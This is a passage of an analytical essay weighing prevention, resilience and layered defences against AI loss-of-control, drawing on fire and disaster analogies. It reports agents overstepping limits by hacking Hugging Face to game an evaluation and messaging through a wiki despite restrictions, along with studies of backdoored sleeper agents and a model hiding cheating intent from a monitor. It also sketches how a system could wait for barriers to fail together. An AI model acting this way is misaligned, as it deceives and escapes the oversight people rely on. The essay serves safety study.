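| AI accident, including cascades among agents | Within seconds | Usually, if somebody is monitoring | No | Poorly, if similar models check one another | Often, from backups | Usually, inside one company |
| AI system working against its overseers | Possibly | It may hide | Yes | It can wait until all are weak | Perhaps not, once copies spread | Inside one company yes, across a country no |

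The row on AI accidents is based partly on real incidents. The last row relies mostly on laboratory experiments and argument.

### Speed and visibility

A cascade among AI agents can grow like a fire or an epidemic, only much faster. Suppose each agent's mistake causes other agents to make an average of 1.2 mistakes a second later. After a minute, a single mistake has grown to about 56,000 a second, too many for any human team to handle. But if limits on the agents' permissions block a quarter of the knock-on mistakes, each mistake causes an average of only 0.9 more, and the cascade dies out after about ten mistakes in total.

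Jackson calls such limits firebreaks. One of his examples is an agent that orders a part thousands of times instead of once. A cap on orders per hour would contain the damage until somebody noticed. These limits don't require anyone to predict which mistake an agent will make.

An AI system that works against its overseers might not grow visibly. It could behave well until it had enough access to succeed, so a responder watching for rapid growth might get no warning.

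Ordinary AI accidents are often easy to see, and OpenAI's monitoring detected the September incident quickly. An AI system that hides is more like a disease with a high R × θ, which spreads before anyone knows whom to isolate. It may be worse than such a disease, because the system is trying to deceive the people monitoring it, while a patient without symptoms isn't trying to deceive the doctor. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

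### Adaptation and shared failures

An AI system that can study its barriers and plan around them is more like a burglar or hacker than a gas leak or a virus. Gas escapes without searching for a way out. Viruses do adapt, and the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected many people who had some immunity to earlier variants, but evolution does not plan ahead.

Suppose three independent barriers are each down 1 per cent of the time. All three are down together for one minute in a million. If a random fault occurs once a day, it will coincide with such a minute about once in 2,700 years. An AI system that watches the barriers and waits for such a minute would get one after about two years. The barriers are equally reliable in both cases, so a safety record based on random faults is weak evidence of protection against an opponent.

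Developers can make waiting harder by hiding the state of the barriers from the system and varying when they check it.

Some of the 2026 incidents fall between accidents and deliberate opposition. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe hundreds of OpenAI agents that reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Agents also exchanged messages through an old wiki website, despite restrictions on doing so. These agents found ways around barriers to reach a goal, which a leak does not do. But the goal was a good test result, and the incidents don't show that the agents were seeking lasting power.

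The wiki messages also show that agents can coordinate, so a company shouldn't count each one as a separate check on the others.

### Damage and false alarms

Many AI accidents are easier to repair than chemical accidents. Staff can restore deleted files from a backup or cancel a mistaken order, but they can't take back private data that an agent has published, or a model's weights once someone has copied them. An agent that controls machinery can also kill people, so the damage depends on what the agent is connected to.

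A false alarm is tolerable when a company only has to pause one training run, but it does much more damage once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same model. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, argues that off switches won't work in practice without human backups, because people will probably refuse to bear the economic cost of a shutdown. A hospital that can work from paper records for a day could tolerate several false alarms a year, but one without that backup might hesitate to shut the model off even in a real emergency.

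Better equipment can also make a response more selective. Jackson recommends that data centres develop ways to isolate one customer's AI system without switching off everyone else's. This would help against both accidents and opponents, provided the operator has found the right system.

### Could fixing visible faults make AI more dangerous?

Putting out every small wildfire can make later fires worse. Correcting every visible fault in an AI model might have a similar effect, because a growing share of the remaining faults are hidden.

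Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which its developer can see 90 and fixes 80. Half of the 20 remaining faults are hidden, compared with a tenth at the start. The model is still safer, because it has fewer faults overall and no more hidden ones than before. This resembles suppression bias, in which putting out mild fires raises the share of severe ones even if less land burns overall.

Correction makes matters worse only if it creates hidden faults, makes them harder to find, or encourages people to take more risks. Two experiments show that training can make misconduct harder to find:

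- **Planted flaws.** In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Some wrote secure code if told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses if told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove such flaws. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise the true trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests without being safer.
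- **Hidden intentions.** In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model while penalising it whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave the intention out and continued to cheat.

Hubinger's team planted the flaws themselves, and Baker's team trained directly against the monitor. The experiments show that correction can conceal a fault, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial models.

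The evidence that correction encourages risk-taking is weaker. A model that seldom makes visible mistakes may be given wider permissions. In the example, fixing 80 faults would double the expected damage if the company then connected the model to systems where each remaining fault did ten times as much harm. Good fire protection can similarly encourage people to build houses in dangerous places, but nobody has measured this effect for AI.

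A mild forest fire uses up fuel and can make the next fire less severe, but leaving an AI fault alone has no such benefit. Developers should therefore still fix the faults they find, but keep some monitors and tests out of training so that good results on them remain informative. Staged attacks on a model are perhaps the closest equivalent to a prescribed burn, because they reveal a weakness at a time and place the developer has chosen.

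### The case for prevention first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom separates terminal disasters from endurable ones, which people can recover from or learn to live with. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl and past influenza epidemics among the disasters that humanity has learned to manage by trial and error. An existential disaster would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Nobody could learn from such a disaster, so Bostrom calls the approach of waiting, limiting the damage and doing better next time "unworkable".

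Bostrom concludes that governments need to anticipate new threats and pay for prevention before seeing an example. He expects markets to provide too little protection, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. People may also fear such disasters too little because they have never experienced one.

Some scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists couldn't safely find out by setting one off, so they did the calculations and concluded that it would not happen. AI developers lack a theory that would let them calculate what a much more capable model will do.

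Foresight has limits too. Bostrom's list of possible disasters includes "something unforeseen", and nobody can take specific precautions against a danger that nobody has imagined. His argument also doesn't identify which AI systems could cause a terminal disaster. If regulators applied the argument to every model, they would forbid many experiments that could do only minor harm, such as losing a file.

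Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to identify the dangerous systems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods will cause human extinction, and they want a worldwide halt. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow a model through training and can't reliably choose the goals it ends up with.
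2. A capable system with almost any lasting goal has reason to resist shutdown and correction and to gather resources, because these help it reach the goal.
3. People can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them.
4. The same methods must then work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair in flight. The comparison understates their worry because an AI, unlike a probe, could recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

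Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed in 2022 that people must succeed on the first critical attempt, but disputed the idea that earlier experiments teach nothing about how to do so. The value of those experiments depends on how many relevant things change between the weak system and the strong one. Suppose there are 20 such changes, and a mistake about any of them is fatal. If developers have an independent 95 per cent chance of handling each one correctly, they have a 36 per cent chance of handling them all. At 99 per cent each, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

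Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is far too immature to reach such reliability. More time would help if researchers could spend several years studying systems about as capable as people before anyone built a much stronger one. It would help much less if the stronger system arrived within weeks of those systems, or if companies used the extra years mainly to make their systems more capable.

### The case for resilience first

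The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the opposite argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them. His "resilience" therefore includes much of what safety engineers call response.

Wildavsky objected to demands that people prove something safe before trying it, because such a rule blocks the experiments through which people discover safer ways of doing things. He gave the example of jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the day. Forbidding exercise would prevent some visible deaths but cause more that nobody would trace to the ban. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand and can predict, but thought resilience was usually better for uncertain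 dangers.

Wildavsky and Bostrom respond to uncertainty differently, Wildavsky with resilience and Bostrom with prevention, because they assume different consequences for a mistake. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power in 1980, argued that trial and error is suitable only when people have good reason to expect that errors will be small and quick to recognise and correct. Most software faults meet those conditions, but a deceptive AI system with copies on computers around the world would not.

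Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the resilience argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to be as transformative as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, but to spread through society gradually, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that further research could show its true probability to be zero.

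Narayanan and Kapoor expect early failures to filter out bad systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it. A system would have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help.

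However, a system that hides its faults could pass this filter, because owners redesign only what they see going wrong. Companies can also give an agent a consequential job before its faults have been found and fixed. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, did so while they were still being evaluated.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience measures that would be useful whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, though they admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and stay ready to change course. But releasing an open model may be irreversible, because nobody can withdraw it from everyone who has downloaded it.

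Kapoor and Narayanan's position has developed as AI has become more capable. In May 2026, Thompson (2026) discussed their view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they describe him as favouring extraordinary government powers because AI brings risks that even its developers can't foresee. They argue that restricting access to models is brittle because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

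Kapoor and Narayanan cite cybersecurity as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than people can. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, although early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage before protection improved. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience. If that continues, a policy that relies on resilience will provide much less protection than they claim.

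Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new organisation that will study this possibility and ways to make society more resilient. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor et al. plan to repeat the tests, which is wise because models are improving quickly. They describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and want resilience to become central.

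A critic in *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. A system might spread slowly through the economy while quickly becoming harder to control. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenders must keep up with adversaries who also use AI.

Jackson instead argues for resilience on competitive grounds. He expects AI accidents to be inevitable and argues that countries and companies can gain an advantage by handling them well. For example, suppose the first country to develop advanced AI gains 100 units of benefit a year and loses 98 to accidents, leaving 2. A rival that starts five years later with accident losses 5 per cent lower keeps 6.9 units a year and overtakes the leader's total benefit about two years after starting. If the leader lost only 50 units a year to accidents,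 the rival would need a century to catch up. Resilience therefore gives the largest competitive advantage when accidents consume most of AI's benefits.

A careful company may still suffer from the mistakes of careless companies connected to it, which gives it less reason to invest. Jackson suggests that companies cooperate or that governments take the lead. His four scenarios range from occasional small incidents to a "firestorm" of damage, but none includes human extinction. They support spending on resilience against accidents but do not address Bostrom's argument about terminal disasters.

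### The case for many measures built up over time

Jason Crawford's *No silver bullet* (The Roots of Progress) draws on the history of city fires. Large parts of London, Boston, Chicago and many other cities once burned down. No single invention ended these fires. Cities acquired powerful pumps, hydrants and professional fire departments. Telephones and automatic alarms reduced delays, and sprinklers combined detection with response. Electric lighting replaced open flames, and builders replaced wood with brick and concrete.

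Electrical equipment at first increased the risk of fire because much of it was badly made. Insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify products, and electricity eventually became much safer than the flames it replaced. Crawford considers removing fuel more robust than removing every possible spark, much as Kletz preferred removing a hazardous chemical to guarding it.

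Crawford criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any measure that would not stop the most powerful imaginable system. Weak measures can add up. If ten independent measures each stop 30 per cent of accidents, fewer than 3 per cent get through all ten. But a system capable enough to defeat one of them may be able to defeat the rest in a similar way, in which case the calculation fails.

The history of fire also shows how much can be lost while people learn gradually. Crawford lists great fires in Boston in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872. After each, survivors could rebuild with better materials, and other cities could learn from Boston's losses. Crawford acknowledges that some disasters may be too catastrophic to allow this kind of learning, and that partial measures can create a false sense of security. He still concludes that people should accept every measure that adds some protection.

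Maharaj, who has a background in ecology, is less optimistic that disasters will teach people. Given how the world has responded to climate disasters, Maharaj doubts that an AI disaster would persuade people who aren't already worried about AI, though some who are worried almost hope for one for that reason. In 2016, Maharaj thought people might avoid every AI disaster, but by 2025 considered this naive.

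Maharaj instead wants to prepare so that an unavoidable disaster causes as little suffering as possible, teaches people something and doesn't set off other disasters. Maharaj's proposals include places free of AI, human backups, more diverse decision-makers, warning systems and quarantine drills. Maharaj prefers measures that carry little risk themselves and warns that some research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable.

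Industrial accidents give more reason for hope than climate change does, since Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon both led to new safeguards. Each accident had an obvious location and a company to hold responsible, whereas the harm from climate change is spread across countries and decades. An AI disaster could resemble either. Human backups and drills would help with many kinds of AI failure, but an opponent that knew about them could attack them first.

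### Whether small failures will teach enough

Most of these positions depend on two uncertainties: whether small failures will come first and developers will learn enough from them to prevent an unrecoverable one, and how much more capable the system will be than the people and tools overseeing it.

If 1 in 100 serious AI failures were catastrophic, and the failures were independent, people would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing 20 smaller failures before a catastrophic one. If 1 in 5 were catastrophic, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion. A system that waited to act against people until it could win would not produce small warnings itself, although weaker models might reveal the same tendency earlier.

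The 2026 incidents show that some small failures have come first, and that companies can learn from them. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after both the July breach and the September incident. This trial and error was useful, but it mostly improved the response to failures that monitors can detect.

People learn most from failures when they can identify the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. After the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence, it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. The harm from social media has been much harder to trace to particular design choices, and regulators have been slow to act. With AI, the cause of harm may likewise be easier to identify when an agent breaks into a computer than when it gives subtly bad advice to thousands of officials.

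Other developers also need to hear about a failure before they can learn from it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that companies may not report every serious incident. It cites an attack on the software repository RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, both of which came to light only after the July breach at Hugging Face. With earlier reports, other companies could have checked their own tests for the same weakness.

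Even a widely accepted lesson may not apply to a much more capable system. When a model is only slightly more capable than its overseers, they can check much of its work, and several imperfect barriers may together be enough. When the gap in capability is large, they might not recognise a dangerous plan even if they read it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a large gap, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control as they adopt AI gradually. The two sides could therefore agree about today's accidents and still disagree about whether to build the next generation of models.

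Researchers can test some of this disagreement. They can stage the same kinds of misconduct with each new model and record how many cases the monitors miss. They can also check whether a fix developed for one model works on its successor in situations not used for training. Waiting to learn from small failures is easier to defend if monitors remain effective on newer models and fixes carry over to unfamiliar situations. So far, frontier models have become harder to monitor. Some training methods carry over to unfamiliar situations, but not reliably enough to show that they would work on a much more capable system.
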